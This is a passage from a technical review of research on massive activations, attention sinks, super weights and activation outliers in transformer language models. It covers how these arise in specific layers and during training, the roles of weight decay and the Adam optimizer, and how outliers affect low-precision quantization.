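Shi and colleagues call the layer where the jump happens the massive emergence layer. They argue that its normalization and feed-forward weights produce the jump together. In Qwen3-4B, their main example, this is always layer 7 for texts from about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

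After the normalization that precedes the feed-forward block, the first token's vector was about as long as the others up to layer 6, but much longer in layer 7. Normalization without gains would make all the vectors equally long, so the difference must come from the gains. The first token's magnitude is concentrated in the dimensions with the largest gains, and those gains amplify it before the feed-forward block receives it.

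The feed-forward weights then continue the process. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly a few entries dominate the output of each of the three feed-forward matrices. The gap in this measure between the first token and the others peaked in layer 7 for all three.

They also removed each part of layer 7 in turn. Without the normalization step, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. Without the feed-forward block, it appeared in the middle layers and then faded. They conclude that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activation while normalization controls its size. But if the activation can appear without this block, other layers must also be able to produce it, at least for a while. This weakens the claim that it arises in a single layer.

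The extreme values also don't always come from a single layer. Two layers produce them in Qwen2.5-7B, several contribute in the models with gradual growth described earlier, and hybrid models rebuild them before each full-attention layer.

### One gating dimension

Mao and colleagues looked for what triggers the massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B by examining the input to the feed-forward block in layer 2, where those activations appear. They gave the model sequences of five random tokens. In one sequence, the first token's normalized vector had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894 and magnitudes below 2 in every other dimension. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.03 in dimension 894.

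To test whether dimension 894 causes the jump, researchers fed the block artificial vectors drawn from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values. When they moved a vector's largest entry to dimension 894, the output contained massive activations. Moving it to dimension 0 or 1742 had no such effect. The artificial vectors carry no meaning, so the response must come from the block's weights.

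The formula shows how one entry can do this. Suppose entry i of the input is x, and x grows while all other entries stay fixed. Each gate value approaches $x\,W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}$ and each up value approaches $x\,W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}$. SiLU keeps the neurons whose gate weight for entry i is positive and shuts off those with a negative one. For large positive x, the output therefore approaches

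$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}>0} W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}\,W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\,w_j$$

where $w_j$ is column j of $W_{\text{down}}$. For large negative x, the other neurons open instead, so a gating dimension works in only one direction.

This sum mixes many columns for most dimensions, but for dimension 894, neuron 1417 alone accounts for 99.98% of the energy of the coefficients (each multiplied by the length of its column). The output is therefore almost a multiple of that neuron's column of weights, which already has a few entries far larger than the rest, as a massive activation does. Squaring also widens the gap between tokens. A value of 8.8 is about 8.5 times as large as 1.03, but its square is about 73 times as large as the square of 1.03.

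Mao and colleagues found a gating dimension in all six models they examined. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the first token's gate values before and after SiLU, where 1 means SiLU leaves their direction unchanged. Layers are numbered from 1.

| Model | Layer | Gating dimension | Sign | Dominant neurons | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1 | 0.86 |
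| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | + | 2 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 3 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 2 | 0.30 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | − | 2 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 2 | 0.92 |

The massive activation appears in a different dimension from the gating dimension. In LLaMA2-7B, the gating dimension is 310, while the extreme values appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533.

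### How far the accounts agree

All three accounts trace the jump to an early feed-forward block that responds to a particular pattern in its normalized input. They variously describe this pattern as a direction, a concentration in dimensions with large gains, or one large entry. These descriptions are compatible if the trigger direction lies mostly along the gating dimension and that dimension has a large gain. Nobody has published a check of this condition, although it would require only the gains and weights of an open model.

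Mao and colleagues object that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* treats SiLU as leaving all gate values unchanged, which is roughly true for only one of their six models, LLaMA-2-7B. They are right about the full set of neurons, but the dominant neurons have open gates, whose values SiLU barely changes. Restricting the quadratic formula to neurons with open gates would probably settle most of the disagreement.

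The accounts also conflict about where the jump happens in one model family. Shi and colleagues place it in layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 7 of the instruction-tuned version. Mao and colleagues place it in layer 2 of the DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek made by further training Llama-3.1-8B. Different criteria could explain the gap of four or five layers, which is too large to come from different layer numbering. Mao and colleagues look for the first block whose output is extreme, whereas Shi and colleagues look for the sharpest growth in the token's vector.

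### Finding a single critical weight

In earlier work, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced activation maxima back to individual weights. They found that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, could raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

Finding the super weight takes only one run of the model. In the layer where the jump occurs, it is the entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ whose column matches the position of the largest neuron value and whose row matches the position of the largest output. In the LLaMA-3.2-3B example, this would be the weight of roughly 0.65 that connects neuron 499 to output 328.

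Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, checked whether the result depends on the text. In 1,000 samples, the same nine weight positions in OLMo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, produced the largest spikes every time. They then set weights to zero in ten models. In five, they used the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In the other five, they chose the largest weights without looking at activations. The table shows eight of the ten:

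| Model | Weights set to zero | Chosen by | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Activations | 8.08 | Infinite |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | Activations | 7.44 | Infinite |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Activations | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | Activations | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Activations | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Weight size | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Weight size | 11.96 | 11.96 |
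| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 | Weight size | 12.21 | 12.21 |

A weight's size alone is a poor guide to whether it produces extreme values. The largest weights in the Qwen model reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, but removing the Qwen weights has no effect. A weight's contribution to the output also depends on the neuron value it multiplies, so a weight of 0.6 on a neuron at 499 adds about 300, while a weight of 1.2 on a neuron at 1 adds only 1.2.

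Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that the phenomenon is not universal. Their experiment can't establish this, because they changed the model and the search method at the same time. The two Llama-3.2 models probably have critical weights that the search by size missed, since both collapsed when Owen and colleagues zeroed their massive activations.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* reports a result that is hard to reconcile with this. Zeroing the extreme values in the feed-forward output raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity from 4.36 to about 1.3 million. Zeroing them one step earlier, at the neuron, raised it only to 4.37, even though this also prevents the massive activation and removes a super weight's entire contribution. Later layers may have rebuilt the values. The paper's table may also contain errors, because it gives the same perplexity, 1,301,562.25,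 for two models on different texts.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares outliers in weights, activations and attention. In LLaMA2-7B, the outlying weights are mainly in $W_{\text{down}}$, in layer 2 and the last two layers, where the massive activations appear and disappear. Their positions matched the extreme neurons and the extreme hidden-state dimensions in 100% of cases. This is expected from the feed-forward formula, since a huge output usually needs a large neuron value multiplied by a large weight. Tokens with extreme activations also matched the tokens that drew extreme attention in 95% of cases, which doesn't follow from the formula alone.

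*Mind the Spike* (2026) describes the same link between weights and activations in models that process images and text, where each affected dimension corresponds to an unusually large row of $W_{\text{down}}$ in an early block. In mixture-of-experts models, finding the source of the extreme values also requires identifying the expert that produces them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are critical to the model.

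### From a massive activation to an attention sink

After normalization, the vector of a token with massive activations consists almost entirely of a few large entries in nearly fixed ratios. Tokens as different as "Summer" and a full stop therefore have nearly the same normalized vector, with a cosine similarity close to 1 in LLaMA2-7B.

Attention compares a query vector from the token that is looking with a key vector from each token it can look at. A key is a linear function of the normalized vector, so a nearly constant vector gives a nearly constant key:

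$$k \approx \sum_{i\in C} \tilde h_i\, W_K^{(i)}$$

Here $C$ is the small set of affected dimensions, $\tilde h_i$ are the normalized entries, and $W_K^{(i)}$ is the row of key weights for dimension $i$. The value vector is nearly constant for the same reason.

A constant key attracts attention only if the queries match it. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. Softmax, the function that turns match scores into attention weights, exaggerates the difference. If the constant key scores 5 points higher than each of 99 other keys, it receives about 60% of the attention.

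The sink token's value vector tends to be small, as An and colleagues found in most heads and layers of LLaMA2-7B. A head that attends mainly to the sink therefore adds little to the hidden state. An and colleagues interpret this as a way for the model to reduce a head's contribution when its output isn't needed.

The order of the layers fits this explanation. Attention comes before the feed-forward block within a layer, so a massive activation from that block can't affect attention until the next layer. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues see attention sinks in layer 8, right after the jump in layer 7. They also mention some sink behavior in layer 7, which the jump can't have caused.

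Mao and colleagues tested the link by changing dimension 894 of the first token in ten sentences. When the dimension had its normal value of 8.8, the token received an average of 89% of the attention in the next layer. When the value was −7.5 or below, the massive activation disappeared and the token's share fell to about 46%. Even a 46% share may not indicate a strong sink, because evenly spread attention would give the first token of a ten-token sentence 29%.

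The same test also shows a limit of the gating account. The share stayed near 89% for every setting down to −2.5, including values near zero, which are ordinary for tokens without massive activations. Either the rest of the first token's vector can also trigger the massive activation, or the sink survived without the massive activation. Mao and colleagues show the activations only at +25 and −25, so their results don't establish which of these happened.

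### Separating the two

Sun, Canziani, LeCun and Zhu conclude in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together because of how current models are built, and that neither requires the other. They trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model and counted a head as having a sink if one token received more than 30% of its attention on average. An earlier section described their version with extra normalization, which kept its sinks while its largest activation fell. Three other versions show different combinations:

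| Version | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training only on predictions after the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Learned gate on each dimension of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The Dynamic Tanh model is good evidence that attention sinks can exist without massive activations. Dynamic Tanh squashes each entry of a vector separately, so a few huge entries can't shrink the others, yet the model still uses the first token as a sink.

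The evidence for massive activations without sinks is weaker. The version trained only on later predictions has a peak activation ten times as high as the standard model's and far fewer sinks. But the measurement used 64-token texts, and this version was never trained to make predictions that early in a text. Sinks might be more common in the long texts it was trained for.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* suggests why massive activations and attention sinks occur together so often. In this account, sinks keep ordinary tokens from mixing too much with one another, and massive activations limit how much of the sink token's own content flows into all of them. In one experiment, researchers suppressed a model's massive activations, and sinks returned once they also removed the sink token's value vector. This fits the account well, because a token without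 a value vector adds no content to other tokens, so there is nothing for a massive activation to limit.

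## How extreme activations develop during training

A newly initialized transformer has no massive activations, so they must form during training. Researchers measure saved checkpoints from one training run to see when they appear, or train the same design several times with one setting changed to investigate why.

### The Pythia checkpoints

EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model over 143,000 training steps. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues tracked the max-to-median ratio of every layer across these checkpoints in all nine models, averaging over ten text sequences.

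In most middle layers, the ratio rises roughly logarithmically and is still rising when training ends. In the first one to three layers and the last one or two, it peaks early, usually within 60,000 steps, and then declines. In the 16-layer Pythia-1B, for example, the ratio peaks early in layers 1, 2, 3 and 16 and keeps rising in layers 4 to 15. This difference between layers is clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters.

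One formula describes both patterns:

$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x}\log(x) + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0$$

Here t is the training step. A sets the height of the curve, λ sets how strongly it declines, and K is the level the ratio finally approaches, while γ and $t_0$ rescale and shift the time axis. Each layer has its own five values. The logarithm makes the curve rise, and the exponential eventually makes it fall. The peak lies where λx log x = 1, which gives x ≈ 5.7 for λ = 0.1 and x ≈ 29.5 for λ = 0.01. A layer with a small λ may therefore not reach its peak before training stops.

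The formula fits closely, with an average R² (the share of a curve's variation it accounts for) of 0.984 over 188 layers. By model, R² ranges from 0.93 in Pythia-14M to 0.996 in Pythia-1.4B.

### What the close fit establishes

A high R² is less impressive here than it sounds, because the curves are mostly smooth, with at most one peak, and a formula with five free parameters can fit many such shapes. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues chose this formula by looking at the curves and say its theoretical justification is an open question. Fitting the formula to the first half of training and predicting the second half would be a harder test.

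In the middle layers, the data barely determine some of the parameters. When λ is close to zero, the formula becomes

$$f(t) \approx A\log\!\left(t + \frac{t_0}{\gamma}\right) + \bigl(A\log\gamma + K\bigr)$$

Only the sum in the last bracket affects the curve, so a larger γ and a smaller K can give the same fit. K is therefore not very informative in a layer whose ratio is still rising. The formula also contradicts the paper's remark that the ratio in these layers would keep rising if training continued, because the curve eventually turns down for any positive λ.

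Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict the five parameters from a model's design. On test layers, the best R² was 0.85 for K, 0.66 for λ and only 0.06 for γ, which largely sets the timing of the peak. Even the higher scores may not hold for other models, because the 188 layers come from only nine designs. If the split was random, nearly every test layer had neighboring layers from the same model in the training data.

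The largest problem with the formula is that it describes a ratio, which can rise because the median falls. McClendon and colleagues fitted it to layer 5 of a 51-million-parameter model and got an R² of 0.999. The ratio rose steadily to about 400, but the largest activation peaked near step 20,000 and then shrank, so an almost perfect fit to the ratio can fail to show when the activation starts to fall.

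### Weight decay

To find out why activations stop growing, McClendon and colleagues repeated the continued training described earlier, this time without weight decay. The median magnitude kept rising instead of falling. They also trained models from the start with different amounts of weight decay. More decay made the largest activation peak earlier and at a lower value. Without any, it did not peak within the 40,000 steps of training.

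The height of the peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay strength, so four times as much decay halved it. A simple balance would produce this. Weight decay shrinks the weights behind an activation in proportion to their size, so its pull on an activation of size m is about δm, where δ is the decay strength. If the optimizer's push toward larger weights weakens as c/m, growth stops when the two are equal:

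$$\frac{c}{m} = \delta m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\delta}}$$

McClendon and colleagues inferred the c/m term from the measured peaks, so the square-root rule is not an independent test of this account. The balance also does not explain the decline. In one run, the overall size of the weights behind the largest activation grew from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell from about 45 to 37. Nobody has explained why these weights came to produce a smaller activation.

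Weight decay has the same effect in much larger models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports training a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, then repeating the run with one setting changed:

| Change | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 1,447 | 11.8 |
| Twice the learning rate | 3,773 | 10.0 |
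| Four times the learning rate | 2,723 | 10.2 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 1,848 | 9.5 |

A model's largest activation is a poor guide to its quality. The model with the highest maximum predicts slightly worse than the standard one, and the best model has a fairly low maximum. More training lowered the maximum here but raised it in Ling-mini, so longer training does not always have the same effect.

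The same set of runs can check an inference that Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues drew from Pythia, that fewer attention heads relative to a model's width lead to a higher final ratio. Width, depth and the number of heads change together across the Pythia models, so measurements of those models cannot isolate the effect of the heads. The new runs varied the number of heads while keeping their total size at 4,096 dimensions. The largest activation was 1,205 with 512 heads, 3,818 with 32 and 3,429 with 16. These results support the direction of the inference, although the effect levels off and the runs measured the maximum instead of the ratio.

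### Size or training recipe

Ahmadian and colleagues asked whether large models are bound to develop outliers. They trained versions of a six-billion-parameter model for up to 75,000 steps, with three strengths of weight decay, four of dropout (which randomly switches off values during training), gradient clipping on or off, and either float16 or bfloat16 numbers. Then they measured how much accuracy each version lost when converted to 8-bit numbers.

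Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, and more weight decay both reduced the loss, while dropout and float16 increased it. One of the float16 versions was already losing noticeably more accuracy by step 15,000.

They then used the most favorable settings (strong weight decay, gradient clipping, bfloat16 and no dropout) to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model lost only about a quarter of a percent of its accuracy, although it was well above the 6.7 billion parameters at which Dettmers and colleagues saw outliers spread to every layer.

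This is strong evidence that size alone does not make a model hard to round. The evidence about outliers is less direct, because the outlier counts given earlier had little relation to the accuracy loss.

### Giving attention an extra entry

If a model develops massive activations to create an attention sink, supplying a sink directly should make them unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving every attention head one additional learned key k′ and value v′:

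$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\; k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the real tokens. Each token can now also attend to an entry that is the same in every text.

They trained three GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with a learned sink token in front of the text, and one with the additional keys and values. All three performed equally well at the end of training, but only the third had no massive activations. Its largest values grew gradually from layer to layer. A sink token may not be enough to prevent massive activations because it passes through the same layers as any other token, so the model still has to produce a constant key for it.

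Sun and colleagues tested only a small GPT-2. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and again found much smaller peaks. But the altered model scored lower throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, so the change may harm performance in ways that the overall prediction error doesn't reflect.

In their one-billion-parameter Llama-style model, the remedy failed. The table adds average accuracy on seven sets of tasks to the maxima given earlier:

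| Version | Largest activation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,416 | 50.3% |
| KV bias (additional keys and values) | 1,512 | 49.6% |
| TVR (weight rescaling) | 235 | 52.5% |
| KV bias + TVR | 158 | 52.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 47 | 49.9% |
| Dynamic Tanh + TVR | 45 | 50.3% |

Attention patterns offer a partial explanation. In GPT-2, the additional entry received much of the attention across the layers. In the Llama-style model, it received most of the attention only in layers 3 to 6, after which attention returned to the BOS token. It is unclear why the Llama-style model still used the BOS token as a sink when it already had the additional entry.

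TVR gave the best accuracy even though its maximum activation was much lower, so smaller activations don't necessarily reduce accuracy. Differences of less than a point between versions could be due to chance, since two runs of the same recipe also differ a little.

### Outliers as a way to rescale other values

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, a January 2026 paper from Alibaba's Qwen team and university researchers, proposes that outliers are useful because they shrink the other values during normalization.

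If a token has 4,096 dimensions, with one entry of 40 and all others equal to 1, normalization turns the others into 0.85. If the large entry is 100, they become 0.54. The model can therefore control the size of 4,095 values by changing one. The large value need not affect the next block much, because the learned gain can shrink it again. In one model, the gain of the outlier dimension fell as low as 0.004, while most others stayed near 1. With that gain, the entry of 100 would reach the next block as only about 0.2.

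The paper tests this idea with two-billion-parameter models trained on 120 billion tokens. Some versions cap activations at a fixed limit, and others can rescale values without relying on outliers. Gated attention multiplies the attention output by learned factors that depend on the token, and GatedNorm does the same after each normalization step. PreAffine multiplies each dimension by a fixed learned number just before normalization, so a moderate value can act as an outlier in that step.

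| Version | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard, capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard, capped at 100 | – | training failed |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention + PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention + GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

The standard model could not train with activations capped at 100, but the version with gated attention could train with a cap of 10. This fits the proposal, but an ordinary cap also blocks the gradient of the values it cuts off, which could disrupt training for a different reason.

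Replacing SiLU with a sigmoid function is a gentler change that provides better evidence. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1, which limits how large the feed-forward output can become. The replacement raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.975 in the standard model, but lowered it slightly, from 1.951 to 1.948, in the model with both kinds of gate. Restricting outliers therefore did harm only when the model had no other way to rescale its values. However, the differences are small, and the paper does not explain why rescaling helps training.

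The results for Dynamic Tanh, under which an outlier cannot shrink the other entries, are harder to interpret. The Qwen team's version trained only at a learning rate of 0.0005 and reached a loss of 2.216, which the paper attributes to the missing rescaling. But the standard model's learning rate was more than eight times as high, which could account for part of the difference in loss. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the standard learning rate was only 0.0003, and Dynamic Tanh predicted text as well as ordinary normalization. The main problem with Dynamic Tanh may be that it makes training unstable at high learning rates.

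The gates also worked in a mixture-of-experts model with about 25 billion parameters. With gated attention alone, the model's outliers grew rapidly early in training and faded as the learning rate fell. With PreAffine, they surged during the first tenth of training and then faded quickly, perhaps because the learned multipliers needed time to grow. With GatedNorm, they did not surge, and average accuracy on 11 benchmarks rose from 52.7% to 54.8%.

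### The optimizer

None of these accounts explains why the extreme values collect in single dimensions instead of spreading over many. One can rotate the hidden state without changing what the network computes, so Elhage and colleagues suspect that the cause is Adam, the standard optimizer, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

This makes the update depend on the coordinates. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1). Ignoring sign, ordinary gradient descent (SGD) moves along (1, 0.1), while Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount and so moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, apply Adam and rotate back, the step is along (1, 0).

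Elhage and colleagues first tested two other explanations. Replacing LayerNorm's separate gains with a single shared gain left the kurtosis as high as before, so the separate gains were not the cause. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the hidden state and the blocks. With one shared rotation, the kurtosis of the hidden state was almost exactly 3, but it was high again in the coordinates that the blocks used. With a different rotation at each point, hardly any heavy tails remained in either set of coordinates. This difference suggests that outliers build up when many layers share the same coordinates. Both models predicted text as well as the original, which is evidence against the idea that rounding errors make the model favor particular coordinates.

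Later work changed the optimizer. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a model with 12 million parameters had special coordinates when trained with Adam but not with SGD. Kaul and colleagues found the same contrast in a GPT-2 with 130 million parameters, where average kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 5.0 with SGD with momentum. The SGD model had slightly lower perplexity (25.3 against 26.6), but it was trained for eight times as many steps.

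Kaul and colleagues then designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients randomly, computes Adam's step in the new coordinates and rotates the result back. They combined it with softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the attention weights so that they no longer have to sum to one. This is equivalent to an additional attention entry with a score of zero and a value of zero. The table shows average kurtosis in two models of 130 million parameters, both with a single shared gain in each normalization step:

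| Training | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama2, first token | Llama2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Adam + softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| OrthoAdam + softmax-1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 mainly affects the first token, where massive activations occur, and OrthoAdam mainly affects the other tokens, where outlier dimensions are visible. The two kinds of anomaly therefore seem to have partly separate causes. But in the Llama2 model, OrthoAdam alone has almost no effect, so the optimizer cannot be the whole explanation.

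The combination also worked in a GPT-2 with 1.4 billion parameters. The first token's kurtosis fell from 1,656.5 to 3.1 and its largest activation from about 56,800 to 182, while perplexity stayed about the same. Rotating the same large vector can't fully explain the smaller activations, because spreading a value of 56,800 evenly over all 2,048 dimensions would still leave about 1,255 in each.

The type of normalization also affects outliers. In a shorter experiment with softmax-1, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3.0 when the normalization had a single gain. With a separate gain for each dimension, as in most language models, kurtosis was 381 with OrthoAdam and 230 with Adam. Because separate gains scale each dimension individually, they may affect some coordinates more than others even when the optimizer doesn't. Conjecture's *basic facts about language models during training* had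 already suggested that outliers come from an interaction between Adam and LayerNorm.

Adam may also help keep existing outliers large. McClendon and colleagues compared the effects of the gradient and weight decay on the weights that produce large activations in Pythia. The raw gradient's effect was about a hundredth of weight decay's, too weak on its own to keep these weights from shrinking. After Adam rescaled the gradient, its effect was stronger than weight decay's. McClendon and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues, who replaced Adam and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers.

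### What changes with the random seed

A scan of a released model covers only one training run, so it can't show which features of its outliers depend on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410M with the same design and data but different random seeds. At the attention sink, the three dimensions with the largest activations were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The number of extreme dimensions and the layer where they appeared also varied between seeds.

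The dimensions that end up largest emerge early in training. In the first version, the final top three already ranked highest after about 4,000 of the 143,000 steps. Their share of the token's energy still grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end, as other large dimensions faded. The max-to-median ratio had largely settled by step 10,000, so it did not reflect most of this later concentration.

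The dimensions can also substitute for one another. At step 16,000, removing any one of the three lowered the sink's share of attention by at most 1.5 percentage points, while removing all three lowered it by 8 points. A method that suppresses one known dimension during training may therefore fail because other dimensions take over its role.

Variation between seeds also limits what we can conclude from the training experiments above, which mostly give a single result per setting. The threefold rise without weight decay is probably too large to be chance, especially since smaller models show the same effect. The difference between 3,818 and 3,773 after doubling the learning rate could easily be due to the seed.

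## Evidence from low-precision arithmetic

Most quantization methods set the rounding scale from the maximum or a high percentile of the activations, so the choice of statistic determines which activations are preserved after rounding.

### Two ways to set the scale

In the usual rounding method, described earlier for 8 bits, the size of one step with b bits is

$$\text{step} = \frac{\max|x|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

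For 8 bits, the divisor is 127. The main alternative replaces the maximum with a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, and clips every larger value to that level.

In the LLaMA2-7B hidden state that Sun and colleagues tabulate, the largest magnitude is 2,622, so 8-bit quantization scaled to it has a step of 2,622/127, or about 20.6. Every magnitude below about 10.3 rounds to zero. The 100th largest is 10.6, so only about 100 of the 40,000 activations stay nonzero, and most of those are badly rounded (10.6 becomes 20.6, for example).

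Setting the scale by the 99.9th percentile of the same hidden state, which lies between 10.6 and 45.7, gives a step between 0.08 and 0.36. A typical activation of 0.2 no longer rounds to zero, but the largest activation is clipped from 2,622 to 45.7 or less. Zeroing the massive activations makes this model collapse, so neither scale is safe.

### A signal-to-noise test on eight models

Chen and colleagues tested both scales on eight of the models in their survey. They set the scale with 128 texts, used 256 texts for the measurement, and rounded only the hidden state with the largest peak. Their measure is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB):

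$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\hat x_i)^2}$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the rounded value of activation $x_i$. At 20 dB, the signal has 100 times as much energy as the error. Replacing every activation with zero would give 0 dB. The last row of the table is calculated from the magnitudes in the LLaMA2-7B example.

| | Scale from the maximum | Scale from the 99.9th percentile |
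|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 29.1 dB | 26.3 dB |
| Most models with medium or high peaks | about 10–14 dB | about 0.2–0.4 dB |
| LLaMA2-7B example | 23 to 37 dB | below 0.4 dB |

By this measure, clipping is almost as bad as deleting the whole hidden state. This is because the measure uses squared values, and the four largest activations in the LLaMA2-7B example hold at least 96.6% of the energy. Clipping them makes the ratio low however accurately the other 39,996 values are preserved. Scaling by the maximum keeps the four largest values nearly intact, so it scores at least 23 dB even though it erases more than 99% of the activations.

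The signal-to-noise ratio therefore provides little information about ordinary activations. It also depends on text length. A longer text adds thousands of ordinary tokens to the LLaMA2-7B hidden state. Their activations all round to zero, while the number of massive activations stays the same. This may be why the models in the survey have lower ratios than the short example.

The maximum alone doesn't predict the error either. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has a peak of 132, close to the 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B, but its signal-to-noise ratio is much lower. The rest of the distribution may explain the difference. Both peaks give a step of about 1, so magnitudes below about 0.5 round to zero. The top 10% value is 6.28 in the 0.8B model but only 0.595 in the 35B model. If those percentiles describe the layers tested, most of the larger model's activations round to zero, and far fewer of the smaller model's do.

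Chen and colleagues present the test as a check that peaks can matter for rounding, not as a general law. The test covers one layer per model and does not measure how well the rounded model performs.

### Erased values and lost accuracy

The structure of the rounding error also matters, and a signal-to-noise ratio doesn't measure it. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, compared real rounding errors with random noise of the same size. When they applied each to the hidden state of a single layer, the noise did far less damage to the models' ability to copy and retrieve information from the text. They attribute the difference to values smaller than half a rounding step, all of which rounding sets to zero, while noise only blurs them.

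To identify inputs at risk, they use the crest factor, which is the largest magnitude in a token's vector divided by its RMS. Four-bit rounding has seven steps on each side of zero, so it erases every value below

$$\frac{\text{crest factor}}{14}\times \mathrm{RMS}$$

In the unrotated models tested, crest factors ranged from 7 to 47. At a crest factor of 47, every value below 3.4 times the RMS in magnitude rounds to zero. Fully rotating the coordinates reduced crest factors to between 3.5 and 3.9, about what Gaussian noise would give. At 3.7, only values below 0.26 times the RMS round to zero, which is about a fifth of the values in a Gaussian distribution.

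Perplexity can understate the damage from low-precision activations. With rotation and the clipping level that gave the best perplexity, four-bit activations raised perplexity by 6–16% but cut accuracy on questions answered from memory by 10–23%. The models mostly lost rare facts. One unrotated model with six-bit activations had nearly the same perplexity as a rotated four-bit version, but lost 11 more percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions.

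Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, measured how the two scales affect the accuracy of a BERT-base model trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question. With 8-bit weights and activations, accuracy fell from 89.66% to 54.33% when the maximum set the scale, and to 50.54% when the 99.9th percentile did. Guessing would score about 50%.

Kaliaperumal concludes that clipping fails because the largest dimensions carry meaningful information. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Clipping at percentiles from 99.0 to 99.99 always gave about 50.54% accuracy, and another failed method gave 49.46%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model gave the same answer every time, "yes" in one case and "no" in the other. When a model has collapsed this far, its accuracy can't be used to tell which clipped values mattered.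 The results also come from one model and one random seed.

### Detection rules built for rounding

A rule designed for rounding has to find values that would spoil a shared scale, even if they are too small to count as massive activations. The oldest widely used rule, from Dettmers and colleagues' 8-bit method, keeps a whole dimension in 16 bits if it contains at least one value above 6. This is looser than their persistence rule for counting outlier dimensions because it can also protect a dimension that is extreme at only one token.

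They first tried giving each token its own scale. That confines the damage from a massive activation to its own token, but it can't contain an outlier dimension, which puts a large value in nearly every token. Their perplexity results show the difference:

| Parameters | 32-bit | 8-bit, one scale | 8-bit, one scale per token | Same, with outlier dimensions in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 25.65 | 87.76 | 30.93 | 30.76 |
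| 2.7B | 14.43 | 15.11 | 15.24 | 14.65 |
| 6.7B | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.25 |
| 13B | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.49 | 12.46 |

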